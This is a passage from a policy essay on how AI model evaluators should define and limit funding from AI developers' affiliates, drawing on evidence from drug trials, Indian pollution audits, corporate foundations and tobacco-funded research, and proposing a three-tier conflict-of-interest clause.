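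Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked. If 50 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.17 to 1.37, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared findings about side effects, too few to show whether sponsored studies differed.

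Some of this could happen without any bias, because companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work. But that wouldn't explain why sponsored studies were less likely to have conclusions that agreed with their own results (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). If conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 other studies, they would match in only about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones.

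Sponsored studies did as well as the rest on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Cochrane concluded that the standard checks miss whatever causes the bias. One possible cause is the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be rigorous without testing whether a competitor's drug is better.

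An AI evaluator could do something similar by testing a model carefully for dangers it is unlikely to pose, or by making only a modest effort to get around its safeguards. A reader who checked the method would find nothing wrong.

Money can also affect which questions researchers ask, even if each project it pays for is sound. The same article describes a study of projects sponsored by the food industry. Of those projects, 40 percent looked at lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity, and 10 percent looked at highly processed food.

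The direction of Cochrane's result seems more likely to carry over to AI than its size. Drug companies often design the trials they pay for, while METR designs its own tests, so an AI developer has fewer ways to shape the outcome. But drug researchers normally have to specify in advance what they will measure, while AI evaluators rely more on judgement, which leaves more room for a funder's interests to influence the results.

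The review also can't show whether money from a company's affiliate, such as the Novo Nordisk Foundation, has the same effect as money from the company itself, because it compares industry sponsorship with all other funding.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Sponsored and unsponsored trials may differ in ways that nobody has measured. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to working arrangements at random. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

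Heavily polluting plants in Gujarat must have an audit every year, and the ones in the experiment normally choose and pay a private firm to do it. Existing rules limited a firm to three years in a row at the same plant and each audit team to 15 plants a year, and they let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

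The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and put about half of them, at random, under a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

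Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, only 41 percent met it. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 percent of readings. The new system cut that to about 5 percent. Plants then reduced their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

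In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were less likely to report compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. So although the new system might have attracted more honest firms, that can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is less certain once the researchers adjust for how much the plants actually polluted, because they had far fewer readings.

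Random assignment and the central fund changed who chose and paid the auditor, while the repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus changed the consequences for auditors of inaccurate reports. The researchers introduced almost all of these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much changing only the source of the money would have improved the reports. They doubt that the parts would work well alone. For example, a plant that could still pick its auditor would look for a lenient one even if somebody else paid.

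There is some evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped as soon as the bonus began. But all those plants got the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have contributed.

For AI, the experiment suggests that independence requires more than refusing a developer's fee. METR takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI chose it as an assessor and agreed the limits of its access. In Gujarat, an engineering college could return to the same chimney, typically within 10 days of the auditor's visit, whereas a second AI evaluator could repeat METR's work only if the developer gave it access. Gujarat's plants also needed an audit to stay open, but most AI developers can still operate without one. A central fund for AI evaluators would therefore probably achieve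 less by itself than the full package of reforms did in Gujarat.

The experiment supports the case against affiliated money only by analogy. Auditors had a reason to please a plant because it could hire another auditor the next year. A foundation that shares most of its directors with a developer can likewise decline to renew a grant, whatever its legal status. Evaluators would plausibly respond in the same way, but Duflo and colleagues didn't test this.

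### What companies' foundations pay for

The best data on affiliated money come from American corporate foundations, the charities that large companies set up and fund. These foundations would normally count as part of the company under the control view but not under the narrow view.

In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) tested whether grants from 324 corporate foundations between 1998 and 2014 followed political power. They counted how many of each company's main lobbying issues were handled by the committees of each member of the House of Representatives. When a member joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation tended to give more to charities in that member's district. Charities with a member of Congress on their board were more than four times as likely to receive a corporate foundation's grant as similar charities without one.

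A company's loyalty to its home region can't explain the link with committees, because the researchers compared each foundation's giving in a district with its giving there at other times. They also adjusted for changes in the district that affected every donor.

They then estimated how much corporate giving was political. A 1 percent rise in the number of relevant issues went with a 0.040 percent rise in the foundation's grants. It also went with a 0.637 percent rise in contributions from the company's political action committee, the fund through which it supports candidates. If those contributions are entirely political, the political share of charitable giving is

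0.040 / 0.637 = 0.063

or 6.3 percent. Applied to the $18 billion that US companies gave to charity in 2014, this comes to about $1.13 billion, 2.5 times what their political committees gave to candidates. The calculation assumes that a committee seat makes charity and campaign money more useful to the company in the same proportion. If the seat did twice as much for campaign money, the political share would be 12.6 percent.

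Even at 12.6 percent, most corporate giving would have no detectable political motive. The finding is still evidence against the idea that a separate charity is independent of the company's interests, but it covers only what donors do, so it can't show whether the charities gave anything in return.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a second study by the same team, examined the recipients by matching foundation grants to nearly a million comments that organisations sent to US regulators about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016. The data included 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits. Regulators have to consider these comments and may give extra weight to a nonprofit that seems to have no stake in the outcome.

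In any one year, only 0.175 percent of possible pairings of a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule. A grant from the company's foundation in that year or the year before raised the figure by 0.133 percentage points, or 76 percent, compared with the same pair's usual rate. The increase was 46 percent after stricter adjustments. Grants made the year after the comment showed no such link under those adjustments, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from like-minded organisations working on the same issues.

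After a recent grant, a nonprofit's comments were also more similar in wording to the company's than at other times, by about 0.06 standard deviations for the same pair. The difference is small and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it is clearly significant in a simpler comparison.

Regulators also seem to have paid more attention to the companies. When one of a company's recent grantees had also commented, the regulator's explanation of the final rule was 16 percent of a standard deviation closer to the company's own comment. In these cases, agencies that normally name commenters also mentioned the company about a third more often.

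### Bought opinions or chosen friends

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for these patterns. Nonprofits may have changed their comments in exchange for money, or companies may have paid nonprofits that already agreed with them, which could then afford to comment. Comparing the same company and nonprofit over time makes the second explanation less likely, though still possible, because the company would have to time its grants to the moments when the two happened to agree.

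One of the team's own checks makes it harder to conclude that the grants changed anyone's opinion. To make sure similar wording didn't hide opposite views, the researchers scored how negative each comment was about the proposed rule. Grants had no detectable effect on how closely a group's score matched the company's. The team reasonably concluded that grantees weren't using a company's vocabulary to argue against it. But if the grants had bought opinions on a large scale, the scores should probably have moved closer together.

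Individual cases look worse. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, which had described soft drinks as "a significant factor" in tooth decay. Around the time of the gift, the association began calling the evidence "unclear". In Ohio, a church leader had raised concerns about an electricity company's pricing plan, and members of the congregation had marched against it. The company's foundation gave the church $100,000 in 2016, and that year the leader's name came first on a letter supporting the plan. These cases show that affiliated money can coincide with a reversal, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because journalists and campaigners look for the most suspicious examples.

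It may not matter much to an AI evaluator's readers whether a funder changes evaluators' views or favours evaluators who are already lenient, since both skew the published findings. A rule that makes evaluators refuse a foundation's money would deal with both problems, while a rule that only forbids the foundation to interfere with reports would deal with only the first.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Regulators often didn't know about the grants in *Hall of Mirrors*, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's connection to OpenAI is obvious. The companies in the study also controlled and funded their foundations. That describes Google.org or the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund better than the OpenAI Foundation, which controls its company. But the foundation's board overlaps heavily with the company's, which makes this difference less important than it looks.

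Research nonprofits seemed less likely than other recipients to start commenting on rules after a grant, though the evidence for this was weak. This is mildly reassuring about organisations like METR. But across all recipients, the link between grants and comments was stronger in industries that a few companies dominate and on rules that attracted many comments, and frontier AI has few companies and is controversial.

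Above all, a comment to a regulator is advocacy, while a model evaluation is meant to be a measurement. To please a funder, an evaluator would have to misread the evidence or avoid looking for it, which is harder than signing a letter. The studies also can't show whether legal separation weakens a company's influence. US companies don't have to disclose their direct gifts, so the team had nothing to compare the foundations' grants with. The results still favour the control view over the narrow view, because all this money came from legally separate charities and some of it apparently served the company anyway.

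### A research foundation with one donor

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World paid for research as well as advocacy, which makes it a closer parallel to a funder of AI evaluations. In September 2017 the tobacco company Philip Morris International announced that it expected to give the new foundation about $80 million a year for 12 years. The foundation described itself as independent and said it wanted to end smoking. Its tax returns up to 2023 showed no other source of money, according to *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* on Tobacco Tactics, a website where University of Bath researchers track the industry.

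The World Health Organization took 15 days to refuse any partnership with the foundation, citing the UN General Assembly's recognition of a "fundamental conflict of interest between the tobacco industry and public health" (WHO, 2017). The foundation's head replied that his work was independent, according to The Wire. In January 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada announced that they would not work with the foundation either. *Heated tobacco products* reports that they regarded its money as tobacco industry money, which their schools already refused.

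The deans and WHO applied a stricter standard than an ordinary control test. If Philip Morris had no formal power over the foundation's board, the foundation was not legally its affiliate. The deans and WHO still objected to where the money came from and what the donor sold.

Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, compared the foundation's activities from 2017 to 2021 with a published list of strategies that companies have used to influence science, and looked for new ones. They found "marked similarities" with earlier corporate efforts, including research friendly to the tobacco industry.

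This is evidence about the foundation's output as a whole, but it can't show that the money changed what any researcher found. The study had no comparison group. Some scientists sincerely believe that smokers should switch to less harmful nicotine products, and Philip Morris, which sells such products, had a commercial reason to fund them. They might have written the same papers with other funding, though probably fewer of them. Legg and colleagues also belong to a research community that had largely rejected the foundation from the start, but that doesn't make them wrong.

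In September 2023 the foundation and Philip Morris ended their agreement about halfway through its term. The company had paid $17.5 million that July and paid a final $122.5 million, which together equalled 21 months of the original pledge. The foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in May 2024. Its head, Cliff Douglas, often says that he made the company "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away", according to Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Unveils New Name, Logo and Website* (2024). The organisation then put most of the remaining money into US corporate bonds and government debt, as Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees* reports.

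In principle, this removes most of the financial incentive, because there is no annual payment to lose and government bonds don't fall in value when cigarette sales do. But WHO repeated its refusal in *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024) because the organisation still ran on the company's money and, in WHO's view, still supported the industry's strategy. Richardson (2024), in *Name Change Doesn’t Change the Facts*, wrote for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids that the organisation's work remained fully aligned with Philip Morris's interests.

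If the critics are right about the work, hope of renewal can't have been the main cause of the bias, unless the staff expect the company to come back. More likely, Philip Morris had set up an organisation whose aims suited the company, and those aims remained after the payments ended. Comparing the research the organisation funded before and after September 2023 would help test this. The comparison would also be useful for AI, because a one-off grant from the OpenAI Foundation would remove an evaluator's hope of renewal without changing how the foundation had picked the evaluator.

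WHO's refusal is a limited precedent for AI because it rested on the tobacco industry's record, and AI developers have no comparable one. *The Attempt of the Tobacco Industry-Funded Entity to Partner* quotes WHO as saying that nobody can take research funded by tobacco companies at face value because of a "decades-long history". Internal documents had shown that the companies knew smoking was dangerous while they paid for research denying that it caused cancer. A 1998 legal settlement dissolved three of the industry's research bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. The case for refusing money from AI developers' affiliates has to rest on incentives, which are similar in both industries, and not on the presumption of bad faith that tobacco companies earned.

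### An experiment on AI evaluators

None of these studies involved AI evaluators, and none isolated the effect of affiliated money on a test result. The evidence from AI consists of incidents such as the FrontierMath dispute, which damaged trust but did not show that any score was wrong.

Comparing published AI evaluations by funding source would not show whether the funding biases the work. METR and Apollo Research, for example, differ in what they study as well as in how they are paid. If one group's reports were harsher, the reason could be the money, the subject or the access each developer gave.

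An experiment could hold the subject and access constant by asking qualified assessors to rate the seriousness of the same logs of models behaving in worrying or ambiguous ways. The organisers would offer every assessor a chance of further paid work and decide at random who would award it: the developer, the foundation that controls the developer, or a charity with no tie to either. The offers would have to be real, because assessors who didn't believe them would have no financial reason to please the funder.

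If the assessors who hoped for the foundation's money were as lenient as those who hoped for the developer's, the control view would be right about bias. If they judged the cases the same way as the unconnected charity's assessors, the narrow view would be right. A result in between would suggest that legal separation reduces bias but doesn't remove it, which might justify disclosure or a cap on the amount of money.

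The main difficulty would be finding enough people. If the effect were as large as Cochrane's, assessors would give a favourable verdict in 64 percent of cases instead of 50. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that difference between any two groups, the experiment would need roughly 200 independent verdicts per group, or 600 in all. The field doesn't have that many organisations, so the organisers would have to recruit individuals and ask each to judge several cases.

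The experiment would also miss two ways a developer or its foundation could influence reports. It couldn't measure whether a foundation funds lenient evaluators more often than strict ones. For that, the foundation would have to let outsiders see every application, including rejected ones, and compare the applicants' earlier findings. It also couldn't measure the effect of a developer's control over access. To measure that, a second team that the developer hadn't chosen would have to test the same model soon after the first, much as in Gujarat's repeat visits.

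## Can the line be written so that it is hard to evade?

Evaluators have to write their rules before anyone runs such an experiment, and some donors who dislike a rule will look for a way around it. With a fixed line, everyone at least knows in advance whether the rule covers them. If it covers anyone with more than 35 percent of a developer's votes, a shareholder with 40 percent knows that it applies, but also knows that they could avoid it by moving five percentage points to a friendly trust.

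Case-by-case judgement is harder to get around, because nobody knows exactly where the line is. *Tobacco Control* began refusing tobacco industry-funded work in 2013. In September 2017 Philip Morris International announced its Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. A month later, without having to wait for anyone to amend a definition, the journal's editors confirmed in *Why Tobacco Control still won’t publish tobacco industry funded work* (Barnoya, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) that the existing ban covered research paid for by such organisations.

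Relying on judgement is risky because the judges may know the donors. AI safety is a small field, and a panel drawn from it could find reasons to call a respected donor's shares harmless but not an unpopular donor's identical shares. Few written policies guard against this. Khabsa, Itani and colleagues (2026) found that only 25 percent of the policies they examined from organisations that produce medical guidelines described how the organisation evaluates and manages conflicts.

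A US tax rule, eCFR's *§ 53.4958-3 Definition of disqualified person*, combines the two approaches to identify people who could use their influence over a charity to enrich themselves. Voting board members and chief executives always count, other charities never do, and everyone else is judged on "all relevant facts and circumstances". The fixed categories leave less room for errors of judgement. Exempting charities makes sense in a law against private enrichment, but an AI evaluator that copied the exemption in its conflict-of-interest rules would exempt the OpenAI Foundation.

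### How other fields write the clause

Open Payments is a US programme that makes drug and device companies report what they pay to doctors and teaching hospitals. eCFR's *§ 403.902 Definitions* (July 2026 text) counts two companies as under common ownership if the same people or organisations "directly or indirectly own 5 percent or more total ownership of two entities". Funds run by Vanguard or BlackRock hold more than 5 percent of most large American companies, so this test alone could link almost all of them. Under the rule, a company under common ownership with a manufacturer therefore has to report only if it also gives the manufacturer "assistance or support", meaning services necessary or integral to making or selling the product.

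Nobody owns a nonprofit, so the 5 percent test would not connect Anthropic to a nonprofit foundation even if one of Anthropic's founders had chosen its whole board. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, but it could argue that its grants to other people do not assist the company.

Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty obliges governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry, and WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013) also call for protecting it from "organizations and individuals that work to further the interests of the tobacco industry". That wording covers a front group with no formal link to any company. But a research group that sincerely believes current AI models are safe also furthers developers' interests, even if it has never taken their money. An evaluator that helps a developer fix a dangerous flaw arguably does too. A rule that excluded people for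 their conclusions would introduce its own bias.

The tobacco guidelines can use such broad wording because they start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health, a premise that AI rules lack. Even in tobacco control, broad wording hasn't produced uniform practice. Fooks, Smith and colleagues report in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* that countries vary considerably in how far they have implemented the treaty, though politics may explain the variation better than drafting does.

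The Internal Revenue Code restricts dealings between a private foundation and its "disqualified persons", who include the foundation's managers, its large donors and their families. The list also includes any company in which these people "own more than 35 percent of the total combined voting power". Because the law adds their votes together, a donor with 60 percent of a company's votes can't take it off the list by giving a spouse and two children 15 percent each. The law also counts shares they hold indirectly.

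The parallel rule for public charities leaves out votes that someone holds only as a director or trustee. Copying this exclusion into an AI rule would leave a serious gap, because the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board hold their votes only as trustees.

Medical publishers have dealt most directly with the problem of affiliated funders. BMJ's *Tobacco industry funding policy*, which the publisher widened in 2024, defines the industry to include "any subsidiary, holding company or affiliate of the same and organisations supported by industry". Truth Initiative, an American anti-smoking organisation, recommends the text in its *Model Conflict of Interest Policy Framework to Protect Scientific Integrity* (2025).

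The phrase "organisations supported by industry" sets no minimum amount of support. In an AI policy, it would cover the UK AI Security Institute, because of OpenAI's grant, and METR, because of its free tokens. BMJ deals with this breadth by asking authors to declare anything doubtful and letting editors decide, though it admits that some decisions will be difficult.

Cochrane bans companies from funding its reviews if they have a financial interest in the topic, but it lets nonprofits fund them. *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content* (Macbeth, Webster and colleagues, 2020) withholds nonprofit status from bodies "exclusively funded by a commercial healthcare organization that controls the funding". Read literally, "exclusively" makes this rule easy to evade, because a body could escape it by accepting one small gift from somebody else. The OpenAI Foundation would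 probably escape it too, because it controls a company rather than being controlled by one. Macbeth and colleagues concede that they could not write specific rules for foundations with a stake in a review's conclusions, and they send those cases to a panel. Cochrane reworded its policies in 2025 without changing the rules.

### Names and numbers

A list of names is the easiest rule to apply, but it goes out of date the fastest. Cochrane's policy gives the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which now has a different name, as its example of an excluded nonprofit. AI organisations change their names even more often. A list from the summer of 2025 would have included Open Philanthropy but not its later name, Coefficient Giving, and could not have included the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Readers may also interpret a list as excluding whatever it leaves out, as WHO's advice on smoke-free laws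 warns about lists of indoor places. An evaluator can avoid both problems by publishing a list as a convenience and stating that the criteria determine who is covered.

The criteria usually need numerical thresholds, and the choice of threshold can decide a case by accident. The OpenAI Foundation's original 26 percent stake in OpenAI is above the 5 percent threshold in Open Payments and the 20 percent test that tax law uses for owners of corporate donors, but below the 35 percent test. It would be odd for the foundation's status to depend on which of these an evaluator happened to copy, so the power to choose directors remains the better test of control.

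Percentages are more useful for limiting money, as long as the limit counts affiliates as one donor. Otherwise, an evaluator that takes no more than 10 percent of its income from any one donor could still get 27 percent from a company, its foundation and its subsidiary, if each gave 9 percent.

Some thresholds favour large companies. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) lets drug and device makers report less under Open Payments if covered products brought in under 10 percent of their revenue the year before. A similar rule for AI would help companies such as Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, but not a start-up that sells only a chatbot.

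Having no thresholds also causes problems. The 2018 editorial *Cochrane's plans to update its COI policy* complained that the policy then in force treated "extremely different levels of exposure" equally. An evaluator whose rules set no minimum amount would have to treat a developer's payment for one train ticket the same way as a million-dollar grant.

### Relatives and former staff

Definitions of family differ. For private foundations, the Internal Revenue Code counts spouses, ancestors and descendants but not brothers and sisters. The public-charity rule includes siblings and their spouses, and Open Payments adds stepfamily and a longer list of in-laws. In Joseph Bak-Coleman's invented example, a man gives his AI shares to his sister before starting an evaluation group. Of these three definitions, only the private-foundation one would exclude her.

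None of the three covers an engagement, such as Holden Karnofsky's to Daniela Amodei in 2017. Cochrane's definition of a personal relationship is better because it includes partners. A rule that also covered members of the same household would have included Daniela Amodei's brother Dario.

The periods for former staff vary widely. California's AB 1405 uses 12 months. Cochrane bars people from writing a review if they worked for a company with a financial interest in the topic within the previous 36 months. The public-charity rule looks back five years, and Truth Initiative gives the same period as an example. Cochrane's *Conflict of interest policy* (2025) requires governing board members to declare financial interests from the past ten years. This longest period requires only a declaration, which is a sensible way to treat old ties.

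A 36-month ban on all evaluation work would exclude many experienced people, because much of the relevant experience in AI comes from developers. Barring people only from assessing their former employer would exclude fewer of them. The waiting period should start only when a person's last tie to that employer ends, including any shares they hold.

Cooling-off periods mostly cover past jobs, but a future job can matter just as much. WHO asks governments to make tobacco-control officials report plans to join the industry within a specified period after leaving office, though it doesn't suggest a length for that period. An evaluator could require staff to report job talks with a developer as soon as they begin, and to withdraw from assessing that developer the same day.

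### When a donor changes shape

A harmless funder can become an affiliate in the middle of a project. Wytse van den Bosch, a Dutch researcher, had a grant from the drug company Vectura when Philip Morris International bought it in 2021. Medical Brief's *Call for leading journals to ban tobacco-funded research* reports that the European Respiratory Society's journal still published the study, on the ground that the grant dated from 2018. That was fair to the researcher, who could not have foreseen the purchase. But if funders could rely on the original grant date indefinitely, a company could buy organisations with long-running grants and keep funding their researchers.

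BMJ's current policy would typically exclude such a paper if the journal had not accepted it before the acquisition. AI evaluators could be slightly more lenient and finish work the donor had already paid for, while disclosing the acquisition and refusing further payments.

The opposite case is a donor that cuts its ties on paper shortly before making an offer. Suppose a foundation shares eight of its ten directors with a developer, replaces five of them in March and offers an evaluator money in April. With three shared directors left, it would pass a test with a threshold of half the board. A rule that looked back 36 months would still cover it. But a foundation that sincerely made itself independent would have to wait just as long, so somebody needs the power to shorten the period once the new directors are clearly secure in their positions.

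### An illustrative three-tier clause

An evaluator could combine these choices in a clause like the one below. The percentages and time periods are starting points for debate, because no study shows what they should be.

1. Tier 1, the developer. The evaluator treats as a developer any organisation that trains frontier models or trained the model under assessment. The same goes for any body that controls it, that it controls or that has the same controller. If several people control a developer together, each counts as a controller. A body also counts if developers' directors, officers and employees fill at least half its board, or if developers together choose half its board or supply most of its money.
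2. Tier 2, material interests. A person or body has a material interest if it holds more than $10 million, or more than 5 percent of its assets, in developers. The total includes holdings of partners, close relatives, household members and bodies it controls, but not broad index funds. Developers' employees, and people who left within 36 months, also count. The evaluator takes at most 15 percent of its yearly income from any one such funder and its affiliates, and at most 30 percent from all of them. Its own staff stay out of assessments of any developer they recently worked for. If they hold a material stake in one, they stay out of assessments of its competitors too.
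3. Tier 3, remoter ties. The evaluator publishes every other tie to a developer that it knows of from the past five years, with amounts, including free products.

Three further rules would apply to all the tiers. The evaluator would consider who originally supplied the money and who chose the recipient, and apply the stricter result. A body that no longer met a tier's criteria would stay in that tier for another 36 months. An outside panel could shorten that period or move a body to a stricter tier, but it could not relax the rules in any other way, and it would have to publish its reasons. These restrictions would limit the panel's ability to favour friends, although it could still treat a donor it disliked unfairly.

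Tier 1 makes an evaluator treat money from developers' affiliates as it already treats money from developers, so what it rules out depends on the evaluator's existing policy. METR would refuse a payment from the OpenAI Foundation, while Apollo Research could charge the foundation a fee but not accept a grant.

The dollar limit in Tier 2 matters for rich funders. At the lower estimate of its Anthropic stake, Good Ventures would be just under the percentage limit, at 4.7 percent, but its stake would be 50 times the dollar limit.

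All four views would object to something:

- Supporters of the narrow view would say that Tier 1 presumes misconduct by charities that have done nothing wrong, and that a small donor can't work out its own tier without a lawyer.
- Supporters of the control view would keep Tier 1 and drop Tier 2, because bylaws are easier to check than private wealth, and a donor could simply misstate its holdings.
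- On the interest view, Tier 2 is too generous. An evaluator could still get 30 percent of its income from people who would lose money if it published bad news.
- People who favour disclosure would point to the cost, since the 15 percent cap would take away almost all of Epoch AI's money from Coefficient Giving.

The last objection is the most pressing, because the clause could force useful organisations to close. A transition period would help. Cochrane gave editors and staff already in post in 2020 five years to end their financial conflicts, and evaluators could have the same time to find other donors, though Epoch AI might still not find enough.

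The table applies the clause and the four views to an evaluator that, like METR, refuses developers' money. "Accept" means the view would not exclude the donor.

| Donor | Narrow view | Control view | Interest view | Disclosure view | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept, disclose | Refuse (Tier 1): it trains the models |
| OpenAI Foundation | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Accept, disclose | Refuse (Tier 1): it appoints OpenAI's board |
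| Anthropic's trust | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Accept, disclose | Refuse (Tier 1): it elects most of Anthropic's board |
| An Anthropic founder's foundation | Accept | Depends on the founder's job and whether the founders count as a group | Refuse | Accept, disclose | Refuse (Tier 1): each member of a controlling group counts |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Accept, disclose | Refuse (Tier 1): Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta |
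| Coefficient Giving | Accept | Accept | Refuse if Good Ventures' stake is material | Accept, disclose | Cap (Tier 2): Good Ventures supplies much of the money |
| Nvidia | Depends on the compute threshold | Depends on the compute threshold | Refuse | Accept, disclose | Cap (Tier 2) for its stakes in developers; refuse if it counts as one or its own model is under test |
| AI Safety Fund | Accept | Refuse only if developers count together | Refuse | Accept, disclose | Refuse (Tier 1): developers jointly run the body that manages it |
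| An employee's donor-advised fund | Accept | Accept | Refuse if the employee's stake is material | Accept, disclose | Cap (Tier 2): the employee recommends the grants |

The result is harsh for Anthropic's trust because its trustees don't profit from the company's shares, though an evaluator that charged fees could still work for it.

The clause is more lenient toward employees than METR's present policy. A junior engineer could give $500, because the cap limits only larger sums. The clause treats donor-advised funds as the tax authorities do, who look past the charity that legally owns the money. The IRS's *Disqualified person* says that people who advise such a fund count as insiders in its transactions, and that being in a position to exercise substantial influence is enough to qualify.

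### A gift through two intermediaries

In April 2021 the journal *BMJ Open* published the plan for a trial in which smokers with diabetes would switch to vaping. The paper listed the company ECLAT as its funder. ECLAT was sponsored by the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which got its money from Philip Morris International. The journal retracted the paper in June 2023, as Retraction Watch's *BMJ journal retracts e-cigarette paper after authors disclose tobacco industry funding* (2023) reported.

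When the authors revised the paper, they added a disclaimer that named the foundation, but they didn't draw attention to it and the editor missed it. The journal's ban on work "partly or wholly funded" by the industry was already wide enough, but the journal had no step at which somebody asked who was behind ECLAT.

Suppose the OpenAI Foundation wanted to support METR without METR knowing. It gives $10 million to a charity with a budget of $40 million. The charity gives $5 million to a research fund with a budget of $20 million, and the fund gives METR $4 million. Each intermediary gets a quarter of its money from the previous link in the chain. If METR traced the money in proportion, it would attribute to the foundation

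$4 million × 0.25 × 0.25 = $250,000

or about 6 percent of the grant. A third intermediary of the same kind would reduce this to $62,500. Tracing in proportion is reasonable when donors give without conditions, but it lets a determined donor shrink its apparent share by lengthening the chain. If the foundation had asked for METR to receive the money, the whole $4 million should count.

Most of the other drafting choices would miss this gift. A list of names would cover it only if the list included the research fund. A control test would not cover the gift, since the foundation controls neither intermediary, and Cochrane's "exclusively funded" would not cover even the first intermediary. BMJ's wording would cover the charity if the foundation counted as industry, but an editor would have to decide whether the research fund, one step further on, was still an organisation "supported by industry".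 Rules on relatives and former staff would apply only by chance, for example if the person who chose METR had left OpenAI the year before. The 36-month rule would cover the research fund only if it had recently belonged to the foundation.

Open Payments has the most useful wording for this case. It covers money that goes through a third party if the company "requires, instructs, directs, or otherwise causes" the third party to pass it on. METR's ban on gifts "at the direction of" developers' employees is similar but narrower, because it names only employees and leaves out "otherwise causes". The illustrative clause would also cover the gift, because its test is who chose the recipient. All three work only if somebody admits to the request or leaves a record of it.

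METR could ask the research fund to confirm in writing that no developer or affiliate had suggested the grant, but an honest fund might still not know what the foundation had told the charity. Open Payments avoids some of this difficulty by making the payer report. Its definition of knowledge includes "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard", so the payer can't escape by avoiding the facts. The OpenAI Foundation is likewise much better placed than METR to know whether it suggested a grant. Before agreeing to assess a developer, an evaluator could therefore ask it to promise that it and its affiliates will publicly disclose any money they steer toward the evaluator, however many organisations the money passes through.
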